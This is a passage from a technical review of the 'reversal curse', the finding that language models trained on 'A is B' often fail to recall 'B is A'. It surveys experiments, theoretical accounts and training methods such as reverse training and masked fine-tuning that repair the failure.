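Berglund and colleagues tested whether the models had failed the reversed questions for a trivial reason, such as odd wording. After three worked examples of the task, they gave GPT-3 models each statement in the prompt in one order and asked for it in the other. The three larger models scored 100% on both kinds of fact, and the smallest scored 100% on one kind and 96.67% on the other.

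The models could evidently interpret the questions, reproduce the invented names and treat "is" as reversible in sentences of this kind, so a lack of these abilities does not explain the failure. They could not use a fact in reverse when they had learned it through training.

This control is easy, though, because the prompt ends with a single statement and a question about it, so the model only has to copy the other half of the statement. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested a harder version in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They put the entire celebrity dataset into the prompt of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, so the model had to pick the right person from many. They also fine-tuned the same model on the same data. For each description, they compared the probabilities the model gave to four names, one of them correct, so guessing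 would score 25%.

| What the model had to go on | Accuracy on reversed celebrity facts |
|---|---|
| Neither training on the facts nor the facts in the prompt | near 25%, the level of guessing |
| Fine-tuning on the facts | near 0% |
| The whole dataset in the prompt | near 100% |

Lampinen and colleagues found out why the score was near zero, which is much worse than guessing. Whatever the description, the fine-tuned model gave its highest probability to one of the names that had come at the end of a sentence in training. It had learned that these names follow descriptions, and it applied this even when the person described was not one of them. This is a very clear case of surface mapping. It also makes the slight lead of the random names in Berglund and colleagues' data less likely to be due to chance.

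Lampinen and colleagues also used 100 comparisons between made-up things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and asked whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Putting the facts in the prompt still worked better than fine-tuning, but by a smaller margin than with more natural material. They suspected that models make poor use of a long prompt full of nonsense words. When they replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, accuracy with the dataset in the prompt did fall considerably.

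Fine-tuning also did better when the facts were related to one another. In another dataset, Lampinen and colleagues took 110 real categories of animals and objects, with their properties, and disguised them by replacing the nouns, verbs and adjectives with invented words. After fine-tuning on short articles about these categories, the model reversed facts more often than chance, though less often than with the articles in its prompt. The related facts probably helped it infer the reversed ones. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" may accept "eagles are a type of bird" because it has also learned that eagles have wings. Isolated facts therefore give a cleaner test of reversal. But most facts on the web come with related facts, so the celebrity experiments may exaggerate how often a deployed model fails to reverse a fact.

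The failure to recall a learned fact in the reverse direction largely disappears when the fact is in the prompt, so it is a poor guide to how a model will do on word problems with blanks or on program benchmarks.

### Training from scratch, and on 46 million facts

Fine-tuning is brief and comes after a model has learned most of what it will learn, so facts learned from the start of training may be easier to reverse. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this with models trained only on invented biographies and questions about them. The biographies described 100,000 people. Each began with the person's name and gave their birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and employer's city.

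Allen-Zhu and Li then trained the models on reversed questions about half of the people, such as who was born on a given date in a given city, and tested them on the other half. The models had practiced the inverse task on 50,000 people, far more help than Berglund and colleagues had given theirs. They still scored near zero on the rest, even when given all six attributes and asked only for a first name. Writing five differently worded biographies of each person and shuffling the sentences made no difference, although the same variety brought accuracy on forward questions above 96%. Neither a dataset 50 times as large nor models more than five times as large helped.

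Accuracy rose only when Allen-Zhu and Li rewrote the biographies to put some of the attributes before the name. They point out that the question then follows the order of the text, so it is no longer an inverse search.

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that generative language models cannot perform inverse search at all. This goes further than their experiments, which cover models that learn by left-to-right prediction and answer immediately. They also describe an exception when a model can write out its steps. When asked for the Bible verse before a given one, GPT-4 wrote down the given verse's number, subtracted one and recalled the verse with that number. This works because web pages print the numbers both before and after the verses. Sentences in novels aren't numbered, and GPT-4 produced the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9% of the time but the preceding one only 0.8%.

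Some evidence also comes from models trained on ordinary text. Berglund and colleagues cite work by Roger Grosse and others, who estimated how much each training text contributes to a given output in models with up to 52 billion weights. Texts in which A came before B had far more influence on the probability of B after A than texts with the opposite order. The method relies on several approximations, but it doesn't require invented facts or fine-tuning.

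In *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?*, He, Wang and Wang (2024) worked at a much larger scale than the experiment with 30 celebrities. They continued training four existing models on 46 million facts from Wikidata, a public database that records each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. For example, given the name of a museum in Munich and the word "architect", a model had to produce the architect's name. The largest model, LLaMA-2-13B, scored 81.6% on a sample of these facts, based on the words its answers shared with the correct ones.

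To test the reverse direction, He and colleagues chose seven pairs of inverse relations and 150 facts for each, and made sure the training data did not contain the inverses. As training went on, the models recalled more of the forward facts, but their scores on the inverses hardly changed. Training did help them, up to a point, to combine two facts into a third, so they could make some use of what they had memorized.

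He and colleagues had less control than the other experimenters over what the models had already learned. All four models had been pretrained on large amounts of text that may have stated some of the inverse facts, so a correct inverse answer could have come from that text. The change during the experiment's own training is better evidence, and it was small.

### When the right answer is in view

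These near-zero scores all come from tests where the model had to produce the missing name, or where the experimenters compared names without showing them to the model. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2024) showed that the result can change completely when the question lists possible answers. Lin, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned six chat models, from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Vicuna and Mistral families, on Berglund and colleagues' name-first and description-first sentences. They asked every question twice, once as an open question and once with four options. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the six models. For the open questions, the score is the share of the reference answer's words that appeared in the response.

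| Training sentences | Question | Open | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Given the name, asks for the description (taught order) | 91.5–97.4% | 65.3–74.7% |
| Name first | Given the description, asks for the name (reversed) | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description first | Given the description, asks for the name (taught order) | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |
| Description first | Given the name, asks for the description (reversed) | 4.9–11.1% | 24.2–28.2% |

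The models showed the reversal curse on open questions. When given answer options, however, they could reverse name-first facts about as well as they could recall them in the taught order. Lin and colleagues treat this as a counterexample to the claim that models cannot grasp that A and B are the same person. They see the reversal curse as mainly a weakness in recalling things backward.

The success has a simpler explanation that requires no backward recall and no stored equivalence. With four names in front of it, a model can go from each name to its description, in the direction that training taught, and choose the name that fits. This is guess-and-check, with the guesses supplied by the examiner. It would also explain why Gemini scored near zero on a four-name test while these models scored above 64%. Lampinen and colleagues kept the names out of the prompt and only compared their probabilities,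 so Gemini had no list of candidates to check. (The wrong names differed too. Lin and colleagues drew theirs from the same set as the right one, so no option had an advantage from its place in the training sentences.)

For description-first facts, Vicuna-13B scored 93.6% on open questions in the taught order. When the same questions came with four answer options, it scored 24.8%, about the level of guessing.

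Lin and colleagues traced this to a tendency to start from names. They asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an option, and counted how often that fact had a name as its subject. The share ranged from 70.5% to 100%, depending on the model and the type of question. Starting from a name helps if the training text put names first, but if it put descriptions first, starting from a name is itself a reversal and doesn't help the model recall the fact. For example, LLaMA2-13B had learned that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne, but when given four names to choose from, it wrote that the composer was Xavier Pendleton and chose him. Lin and colleagues tried several ways of training the models out of this tendency, with little success, and found a similar pattern with a separate set of facts about books and their stories.

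The drop from 93.6% to 24.8% may matter as much as the reversal curse for judging robustness. Only the format of the question changed, not its direction, yet the model could no longer use the fact. A tester who had asked only open questions would have concluded that the model knew who composed "Abyssal Melodies", when it had only linked one form of question to one answer.

### Results on newer models

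The 2023 and 2024 experiments used models that are now several generations old. Lampinen and colleagues provided a first update with results on Gemini 1.5 Flash, and two 2026 studies have repeated the celebrity test on later models.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, used Gemma-3 4B, a small open model from Google. With standard next-word training, its accuracy on reversed facts was again near zero. Training methods that hide parts of a sentence and make the model fill them in did much better. Coda-Forno and colleagues also showed the model about half of the celebrity facts in both orders, which was more help than Berglund and colleagues had given.

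A companion test applied the same idea to a model trained from scratch. The data described 1,000 made-up entities linked by 20 relations, which gave 20,000 facts. Training included both directions for all but 200 of them. The model saw only the forward direction of those 200, and under standard training it failed to reverse them. Because 99% of the facts appeared in both directions, this failure can't be explained by a shortage of two-way examples, which was a possible problem with the 30 used in the earlier test.

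Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, tested whether written reasoning can make up for the missing direction. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already produces long chains of thought, on the invented facts. They then trained it on examples of reasoning that probes the model's own memory, and afterward rewarded it for correct answers. They also had it practice writing out random names from the dataset so that it could at least produce them.

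The trained model's accuracy on reversed celebrity questions was well above chance, but well below its accuracy with the facts in its prompt. Chaudhry and colleagues attribute the gain to the model generating a name, recalling what it can about that person and checking whether the description fits. So the model still lacks the reverse link and works around this by using the forward link many times. The check is unreliable because the model often fails to verify facts from its own memory. LLaMA2-13B's confident sentence about Xavier Pendleton shows how such a check can go wrong.

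Reasoning helped more when the model had another route to the answer. On the disguised animals and objects, it worked well for reversals that the model could also reach by combining several learned facts. For some simple deductions in this set, the model did about as well by reasoning as it did with all the facts in the prompt. The skill also carried over to a second set of facts on which the model had received no training in reasoning.

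None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026. Accuracy stayed flat as models grew from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, so size alone seems unlikely to remove the effect. More reliable reasoning might hide much of it, at least where a model can list the candidate answers.

### Whether this is a failure of logic

Berglund and colleagues suggested that their result could be read as a basic failure of logical deduction in the training process. If A is identical to B, then B is identical to A, but training a model on one statement does not raise the probability it gives the other.

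Many readers objected that the models had never been trained to produce the reverse. *Enhancing LLM Knowledge Learning through Generalization* (2025) explains this in terms of supervised learning, where a model learns from inputs paired with correct outputs. The sentence "A is B" gives the model the input "A is" with the output "B". Learning the reverse would take a different example, with the input "B is" and the output "A", and no paraphrase that keeps A in front provides one. A French–English dictionary similarly contains the information needed to translate its entries into French, but someone who starts with an English word can't look it up.

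Jeon and colleagues share a related objection that swapping A and B does not always give a valid reversal. This is a fair criticism of the slogan, but it doesn't affect the experiment much, because Berglund and colleagues wrote each description to fit only one person.

Their answer to the main objection doesn't depend on logic. They argue that reversing facts would make a model better at prediction, the one thing its training does ask for. Writers vary the order of their sentences, and the two versions of a fact often occur in the same document. So if a collection of texts contains "n is d", for a name n and a description d, it is more likely to contain "d is n" as well than to contain a reversed sentence about a randomly matched name n′ and description d′:

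P("d is n") > P("d′ is n′").

If a model had learned from earlier training that "n is d" and "d is n" tend to occur together, training it on "n is d" would also raise the probability of "d is n". Berglund and colleagues call this meta-learning, meaning that the model has learned how to learn from new text. They tested for it directly by comparing the probabilities of right and random names, and found that training made the right names no more likely than the random ones.

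The order of the training sentences doesn't explain why Daphne Barrington's name is no more likely than a stranger's once the model has been given the description and asked for a name. One could take 30 sentences with her name at the front, and none with it at the end, as evidence that people don't say it the other way round, but that might justify only a low probability for the reversed sentence as a whole.

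The argument from meta-learning shows that reversal would be useful to a model, but not that we should expect next-word training to produce it. Berglund and colleagues themselves suggest that it might not, because each update to the weights improves the prediction of B from A without accounting for a later need to predict A from B. Coda-Forno and colleagues' test with 20,000 facts supports both sides. Reversal was about as regular as a pattern in training data can be, so the model did fail to learn something that its data contained, as Berglund and colleagues would say. But it failed under almost ideal conditions, which is what the objectors would expect if practice in one direction does not train the other.

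The models seem to understand the relations themselves. With suitable amounts of training, the small models that Zhu and colleagues taught about invented families correctly answered more than 95% of questions about an unstated inverse relation, as long as the questions kept the order of the training text. Reversing the order lowered accuracy about as much for symmetric relations such as "friend", which have no separate inverse word to learn. Calling this a failure of logic is therefore misleading, because the models can apply the rule. But they must first retrieve the fact, and whether a question lets them do so depends on the word order of the training text.

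## Theory and small trained models: why the reverse direction is not learned

The training objective gives part of the reason why models fail to retrieve a fact against the order of their training text. Suppose that each name is a single token. For the sentence "A is B", training raises the sum

log P(A) + log P("is" | A) + log P(B | "A is").

The last term trains the model to answer the forward question. Answering the reversed question requires a high P(A | "B is"), which is not in the sum. The model is also trained to produce A, but only at the start of the sentence, before B has appeared.

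A perfect forward memory would still determine the reversed answer. For a sentence that ends in B, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it began with A:

P(A | B) = P(A) × P(B | A) ÷ Σ P(A′) × P(B | A′),

where the sum runs over every name A′. Take 1,000 equally common names, and suppose the model gives a description a probability of 0.9 after the right name and 0.0001 after each of the others. The right name then gets a probability of 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.0999), or about 90%. But this takes 1,000 forward lookups, and a model that answers at once makes only one prediction. A chain of thought that lists names and checks each of them is a rough version of the same sum.

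Coda-Forno and colleagues found direct evidence that the missing term matters. Two methods that train a model to restore hidden words scored 86.4% and 45.0% on the reversed celebrity facts. Both fell to 0% when the experimenters never hid the celebrity's name, so the model never had to work it out from the description.

The training objective alone doesn't determine whether a model learns the reverse direction, though. A model uses the same weights for all its predictions, so training on "A is B" could raise P(A | "B is") as a side effect. Whether it does depends on how the weights store facts.

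### Rows, columns and an empty block

In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, Hanlin Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) explained why a very simple model, which scores each possible next token from the current token alone, doesn't learn the reverse direction. (Yihua Zhu led the 2026 study of invented families.) If every token has its own coordinate, the model is a table with a row for each current token and a column for each next token. Training on Daphne Barrington's name followed by her film raises the entry in her row and the film's column, and lowers the other entries in her row. Answering the reversed question uses the film's row, which hasn't changed.

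They also proved a version in which tokens have long random codes that overlap slightly. The training data contain many pairs in both orders and one pair in a single order. Let L be the loss on the training data, meaning the average penalty for giving right answers a low probability, and let R be the loss on the missing reversal. With high probability, at every time t in training,

R(t) ÷ R(0) ≥ (L(t) ÷ L(0))^ε,

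where ε can be as small as one likes if the codes are long enough. With ε = 0.01, cutting the training loss to a thousandth of its starting value still leaves the reversed loss at 93% of its starting value or more.

Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to weigh each earlier token. For a simplified transformer with one layer, Hanlin Zhu and colleagues proved that the probability of the reversed answer never rises above 1/M, the chance of a random guess among M tokens. In that model, however, the answer depends only on the entity and not on the relation word. The model therefore cannot use a rule such as "wife" is the inverse of "husband", so its failure is not very surprising.

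Their experiment is more convincing. A 24-layer GPT-2-style model learned 140 pairs in both orders and 60 in only one. Each entity was a single token. Averaged over ten runs, the model's answers for the 60 pairs in the order it had not learned were no better than random guesses.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, gave the relation a role. Their one-layer model reads an entity s and a relation r, and scores each possible answer y as

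score(y) = W[y, s] + W[y, r],

leaving out a constant factor. W is a matrix of weights with a row for each answer and a column for each input. If the facts are marriages, such as "Alice's husband is Bob", the part of W that connects names to names has four blocks:

| Answer | Input is a wife's name | Input is a husband's name |
|---|---|---|
| Wife's name | identity (Alice → Alice) | reverse (Bob → Alice) |
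| Husband's name | forward (Alice → Bob) | identity (Bob → Bob) |

Training on forward facts has to fill the diagonal of the forward block, so that each wife's own husband outscores the other husbands. Many matrices would do this, and some also fill the reverse block, so the outcome depends on which matrix training produces. Ma and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem about gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps. According to the theorem, long training in this kind of model tends toward the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm among those that give every right answer a lead of at least 1. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along each independent direction. Keeping this sum small therefore tends to produce a matrix made of few patterns.

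The entries for one couple are enough to show the effect. Set the forward entry to 1, both identity entries to d, and the reverse entry to g. This two-by-two matrix has the nuclear norm

√(1 + g² + 2d² + 2|d² − g|).

Forward facts put no demand on the identity entries, so d can be 0, and the norm is then 1 + |g|. Any weight in the reverse entry only adds to it, so the reverse block stays empty. When the question is who Bob's wife is, the model gives every wife the same score, and the right one has a lead of zero. (It does prefer wives to husbands, because Ma and colleagues represent "wife of" as the exact negative of "husband of". The model gets the kind of name right, but not the name.)

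Identity examples such as "The name of Alice is Alice" tell the model nothing about who is married to whom. But they force both identity entries up to at least 1, and this changes which matrix has the smallest norm:

| Reverse entry g | Norm with forward facts only (d = 0) | Norm with identity examples added (d = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.24 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

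At g = 1 all four entries are equal, so a single pattern describes the whole matrix, and setting the reverse entry to zero would raise the norm. The full problem has more terms. For two or more couples, Ma and colleagues prove that if there is a single best solution, the reverse entry is positive and the correct wife scores higher than every other name.

No full language model meets the assumptions of this proof. Attention is fixed and always gives the entity and the relation equal weight. Each entity is a single token with its own coordinate. The network has one layer and only one pair of relations to learn. The proof also assumes that "wife of" is the exact opposite of "husband of", which is part of what a real model would have to learn from text.

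### Identity examples in a real model

Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on 100 randomly matched couples, and separately on 100 pairs of parents and children. Accuracy on reversed questions stayed at about 0% when the training data contained only forward facts. Adding identity examples raised it to about 50% on both tasks.

However, the plain identity examples failed completely. The 50% came from a rewritten set with three kinds of statements: the name of Alice's husband is Bob (repeated six times), the wife of Alice's husband is Alice, and the name of Bob is Bob. In the one-layer model, both sets lead to the same optimization problem, so the theory predicts that both should work. The plain set's failure is a reason to doubt that the theory describes what happens inside Llama.

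The rewritten set also somewhat resembles reversed training. "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" makes Alice the answer to a question about a wife, and another example identifies Alice's husband as Bob. The model still has to infer the answer by combining the two, but the first example is much more like the test question than "Alice's husband is Bob" is. The first example can also teach the model to copy a name from the question. Early in training, the model nearly always answered "Bob" when asked for Bob's wife. The rate of this error fell to about 10% within 200 steps and then slowly rose again.

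Reversed accuracy depended heavily on the length of the names. It was nearly 100% when the "names" were one-token numbers such as "34", about 50% for two-token names and 10% for three-token names. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, also had a large effect. Accuracy was 12% at a weight decay of 0.15, 55% at 0.30 and 33% at 0.45. The theory implies that weight decay should have some effect, since it also favors matrices with a small nuclear norm.

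Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that weight decay made an even bigger difference in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*. They trained 27 left-to-right transformers from scratch on 1,000 invented families of ten people. For half of the families, the text left out who anyone's father or mother was. A model could infer this from facts such as "the son of B is C", but in the test, models were given C and had to name B, the reverse of the order in the text. Every model learned its training facts perfectly, but all those with weight decay below 1.0 failed the test. At higher settings, some runs reached nearly 100% while others, which differed only in their random starting point, still failed.

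This test is easier than the one with celebrities because members of a family share their middle and last names, which leaves three candidates for each answer. Guessing among them gives 33%. Even so, a score near 100% is strong evidence that left-to-right training does not make reversal impossible.

The successful models also stored relations in a form that Hanlin Zhu and colleagues' table lacks. For each relation, Kim and colleagues fitted a matrix that scored how well the model's internal representations of two people matched that relation. In a successful model, swapping the rows and columns of the "husband" matrix produced a matrix that worked for "wife". If a model stores relations this way, learning a fact about a marriage in one direction also stores it in the other.

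### Invented families that separate order from relation

A model may fail a reversed question because it doesn't know which words are inverses, or because it can't retrieve a fact in the opposite order from training. To tell these apart, Yihua Zhu and colleagues generated small family graphs, each with three people and their jobs. A training graph has seven facts: an inverse pair stated both ways ("A is the husband of B", "B is the wife of A"), a symmetric relation stated both ways, and three jobs. In another 500 graphs, used for evaluation, each relation is stated only one way. A program turned the facts about relations into sentences of four forms, all with the subject first, and shuffled the sentences within each paragraph. The researchers trained 12-layer models on this text, and then on answering questions about the training graphs only.

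Under the best settings, the models answered over 95% of questions correctly about inverse facts they had never read, as long as the question kept the taught order. But accuracy peaked at about 50% when a question reversed the order of a fact they had read, as in "Who is the father of B?"

A peak of 50% is far above the near-zero scores on celebrities. The shuffled paragraphs may explain the difference. If a sentence about B's job comes just before "A is the father of B", the model gets some training in predicting A after B.

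Another test used new names to check whether the models had learned a rule or only facts about particular people. The prompt stated a fact and the model had to complete its inverse, as in "A is the father of B. B is the son of". Accuracy stayed near 0% until training included more than 2,000 graphs, then rose steeply. When the prompt ended in a question instead, accuracy began to rise only after 20,000 graphs and reached about 85%.

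The variety of the text mattered as well as the number of families. With 10,000 graphs, Yihua Zhu and colleagues varied how many differently worded paragraphs described each graph:

| Paragraphs per graph | Accuracy on inverse relations | Accuracy on symmetric relations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5% | 18.7% |
| 3 | 30.2% | 52.0% |
| 5 | 66.6% | 89.6% |
| 10 | 95.0% | 97.0% |

More paragraphs also mean more text, so these figures don't isolate the effect of variety. But variety did not make up for a shortage of families. With 2,000 graphs, accuracy stayed at 0% even with 100 paragraphs per graph.

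A pretrained GPT-2 also showed this jump, as models trained from scratch had. Its accuracy on inverse relations rose from 6.0% to 37.5% after 30,000 graphs and 98.9% after 50,000. Learning the rule that a father's father is a grandfather took more data, with accuracy near 0% at 50,000 graphs and 47.6% at 100,000.

Yihua Zhu and colleagues point out a weakness in the test with new names. A prompt about two people contains only two names, so a model can do well by giving the one the last sentence has not used. The thresholds may mark the point where models learn to do this. The questions about stored facts don't have this problem, because the prompt doesn't contain the answer.

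Accuracy on missing inverse facts fell as the number of graphs grew, and was below 5% at 200,000. Deeper models did much better, so the drop probably occurred because a model of fixed size had many more people to remember. One-layer models did poorly even on inverse facts in the taught order, while three layers could be enough for high accuracy. The theorems about one-layer transformers therefore describe networks that may be too shallow even for this inference, which is easier than reversal.

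Two further comparisons led Yihua Zhu and colleagues to attribute the failure to left-to-right prediction. The training text gave jobs in both orders ("chef is the job of A", "A works as a chef"), and accuracy was nearly the same for the questions "What is the job of A?" and "A's job is what?" This is weaker evidence than it appears because both questions give the person and ask for the job. The comparison doesn't test whether the model can retrieve a person from a job.

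The other comparison was with a diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. It showed no gap and was about 4% better on reversed questions. This fits the idea that the direction of training matters, though the diffusion model also trained on a different mixture of paragraphs and single sentences. Yihua Zhu and colleagues treat the result as qualitative. Most of their figures come from single runs, and they did not test how order affects a pretrained model.

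### One person, two representations

Left-to-right prediction is not enough to cause the failure, because some ordinary left-to-right models can learn to reverse facts. Boshi Wang and Huan Sun trained several in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* They removed names and gave each entity and each relation a single learned vector. They trained the models on facts about one group of entities in both directions, which let the models learn six pairs of inverse relations. For a separate group, they trained the models on one direction of each fact, chosen at random, and tested them on the other.

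Their measure was mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 for a right answer in first place, ½ for second place, ⅓ for third and so on. Scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.975, for models with 1 to 18 layers and 2,500 to 100,000 entities in the two-way group. (These are the best scores at any point in training, chosen on the test questions themselves, so they are somewhat flattering.)

Wang and Sun then gave each entity a two-token name, like a first and last name, with ten entities sharing each token. Accuracy under ordinary training was 0.0%, regardless of model depth. The facts and the objective were essentially unchanged, so the difference must come from the names.

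One of two proposed causes is that the model represents the same person differently in different roles. When Bob is in the question, the lower layers build a representation of him from the tokens of his name. When Bob is the answer, the upper layers build a representation that predicts those tokens. Nothing forces the two representations to match, so a fact about Bob as an answer may not be available when he is in the question. This is a version of what cognitive scientists call the binding problem, which is the problem of how a brain or network joins separate pieces of information into one concept.

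The other proposed cause is interference between similar names. Suppose two names produce activity patterns α and β in one layer, and the next layer turns these into representations a and b of the two people. A training step of size η that tries to correct both changes a by

Δa = −η(α·α) ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) ∂L/∂b.

The first term is the correction for a. The second is a fraction of the correction for b, which depends on how much the two patterns overlap. If α·α is 1 and α·β is 0.3, then the model's representation of a also shifts by 30% of the correction for b.

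To test the idea about roles, Wang and Sun had the model predict an entity's internal representation instead of its name, so that the same lower layers represent a person in both roles. The score rose to 0.864 in a model with one lower and one upper layer, but was only 0.230 with three lower and 18 upper layers. It also fell when names shared more tokens. Both results are consistent with interference, which should build up from layer to layer. A memory layer that gives each name something close to its own slot helped considerably with the new objective, but reversal still failed when the model predicted names as usual, which suggests that the mismatch between roles is the main obstacle.

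These successes required a lot of help. Wang and Sun had to specify where in the network an entity's representation sits, and the memory layer works only if every entity has exactly one name. The model also didn't have to produce the name, since scoring compared its predicted representation with those of all the entities. Wang and Sun acknowledge that the underlying problem is far from solved.

### Where the accounts conflict

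Yihua Zhu and colleagues and Wang and Sun agree that a model can learn what an inverse relation means. They disagree about whether left-to-right training is the root cause of the failure. Some of the experiments bear on this more than others:

| Experiment | Prediction if left-to-right training is enough to cause failure | Prediction if mismatched or overlapping representations cause it | Result |
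|---|---|---|---|
| One vector per entity, thousands of entities in two-way facts | fails | succeeds | succeeds (Wang and Sun) |
| One token per entity, 140 two-way pairs | fails | should succeed, given enough data | fails (Hanlin Zhu and colleagues) |
| Longer names | little effect | worse | worse (Ma and colleagues) |
| Diffusion model | no gap | no gap, if training covers both roles | no gap (Yihua Zhu and colleagues) |

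Models can learn to answer the reversed question when they represent each entity with one vector, which is strong evidence against the claim that training order alone explains the failure. Left-to-right training explains why a model gets no direct practice at the reversed question, but something else must determine whether it learns to answer it anyway.

The effect of name length is suggestive, though a longer answer also gives the model more chances to make a mistake. If the model had the same independent chance of getting each token right, 50% accuracy on two-token names would imply about 71% on one-token names and 35% on three-token names. The actual scores of nearly 100% and 10% are much further apart. But the one-token names were numbers, which may differ from ordinary names in other ways.

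Yihua Zhu and colleagues' results can't distinguish between the accounts. Their names have three parts, each drawn from a pool of 100. The 2,000 training graphs and 500 evaluation graphs contain 7,500 people, so about 75 people share any given part. Wang and Sun would predict severe interference between such names, and therefore a failure to reverse, without attributing the failure to left-to-right prediction.

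The two single-token experiments may disagree because of the amount of two-way data, or because of the roles in which the models had seen each entity. In Hanlin Zhu and colleagues' data, each of the 60 test pairs occurs in only one sentence. The model had never seen the entity in the reversed question as an input, or the right answer as an output. Wang and Sun's entities took part in facts about several relations in random directions, so nearly all of them had been inputs and outputs. The same is true of the families in Kim and colleagues' data, while the invented celebrities are more like Zhu and colleagues' isolated pairs. A model may need other facts about a person to connect that person's roles as input and output.

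Coda-Forno and colleagues' from-scratch experiment doesn't fit this explanation. Nearly all of its facts appeared in both directions, so every entity appeared often in both roles, yet standard training still failed. Wang and Sun trained for three million steps, and Kim and colleagues succeeded only in some runs, and only with strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Training length and weight decay may therefore matter as much as the facts.

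## Training methods that repair reversal, and what they change inside the model

Most attempts to repair reversal give the model practice in the missing direction rather than relying on weight decay. Several let a model answer both what Daphne Barrington directed and who directed "A Journey Through Time".

A repaired model might store one fact that it can use in both directions, or two separate facts that each work in one direction. The second case is like a French–English dictionary with an English–French half added. Readers can look words up both ways, but correcting an entry in one half leaves the mistake in the other.

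### Training on reversed text

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text twice, once as written and once in reverse. The model still predicts from left to right, and the reversed text serves as a second language. They tried several ways of reversing a sentence:

| Version | Training text |
|---|---|
| Original | Daphne Barrington is the director of A Journey Through Time |
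| Word reversal | Time Through Journey A of director the is Barrington Daphne |
| Name-preserving reversal | A Journey Through Time of director the is Daphne Barrington |
| Random segments | Journey Through Time / the director of A / Daphne Barrington is |

In the last version, the slashes stand for a special marker, and the sentence breaks in different places each time the model sees it.

Reversal training works much better on longer names when it keeps each name intact. Golovneva and colleagues paired up invented names made of code words, then trained a model on every pairing forward and on half of them backward as well. When tested backward on the other half, the model scored 0% after ordinary training. With word reversal, it scored 95.8% when names had two words, but 16.9% with three words and 2.0% with five. With name-preserving reversal, it scored 100% at every length. Reversing random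 segments also gave 100% for five-word names when segments could be up to five words long, but only 22.7% when the limit was two.

They then repeated Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with invented biographies. Given all six facts about a person, the models had to produce either the full name or only the last name:

| Training | Full name | Last name only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Word reversal | 0.0% | 99.3% |
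| Name-preserving reversal | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| Random segments of up to 25 tokens | 99.8% | 1.1% |

A model that names the right person 99% of the time can almost never give the last name by itself, because it has learned to produce the first name after the biography and the last name after the first. The word-reversed model was trained with the last name first, so it has the opposite ability. Both models have learned to link the biography to the name only in the order used in the reversed text, which is much narrower than a general link between the biography and the person. None of the models could name a person from the birth date alone, probably because the name came after all six facts in the reversed text and the models had learned to predict it from all six together.

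On the invented celebrities, name-preserving reversal raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy on reversed name-first facts from 0% to 89.7%. On description-first facts, where the model has to produce the description, accuracy with this method was only 6.0%. Reversing random segments raised that to 70.0%, because a long segment can keep a whole description intact, while the name-preserving method breaks up everything except names.

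Pretraining on reversed text had a smaller effect on real facts. Golovneva and colleagues gave models with 1.4 billion weights ten attempts to name the celebrity child of a given parent. The model trained partly on reversed text succeeded on 10.4% of questions, compared with 3.9% for an ordinary model trained with the same amount of computation.

In *LEDOM*, Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained models only from right to left. Given "is the author of Harry Potter", their model adds "J.K. Rowling" before it. They describe this as resolving the reversal curse, but predicting earlier words from later ones is what they trained the model to do.

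### Hiding words and restoring them

A model can also practice the missing direction without reading anything backward. In an ordinary language model, each word's representation draws only on earlier words. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, removed this restriction during fine-tuning. Their method replaces about 15% of the tokens with a filler and trains the model to restore them using the text on both sides. If the filler replaces "Daphne", the model must infer the name from the words that follow, including the film's title.

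Llama models encode how far apart two words are, but in pretraining they attend only to earlier words. Lv and colleagues therefore had the model treat a word three places ahead, for example, as if it were three places behind. Half of the training steps used ordinary next-word prediction to keep the model's writing fluent, and at test time the model worked from left to right as usual.

This raised accuracy on reversed name-first facts from 0% to 68.3% for Llama-7B and 71.7% for Llama-13B. The GLM family of models allows a cleaner comparison because it supports both kinds of training. The 2B and 10B versions both scored 0% after next-word training on the celebrity facts. After training to fill gaps in the same facts, the 2B version scored 88.0% and the 10B version scored 74.0%. The models and data were the same, so the improvement came from the training objective.

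On description-first facts, Lv and colleagues found that their method made the right description more probable, but the model hardly ever produced it exactly. On mathematics problems with a missing number, the method raised accuracy only from 5.3% to 6.5%.

Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs*, get a similar effect without changing the model's attention. They hide a random share of the text's tokens, between 5% and 95%, put this masked copy in the prompt, and train the model to write the complete text. Given "____ ____ is the director of A ____ Through Time", for example, the model reads the description before it has to write "Daphne Barrington", so ordinary left-to-right prediction gives it practice in getting from the description to the name.

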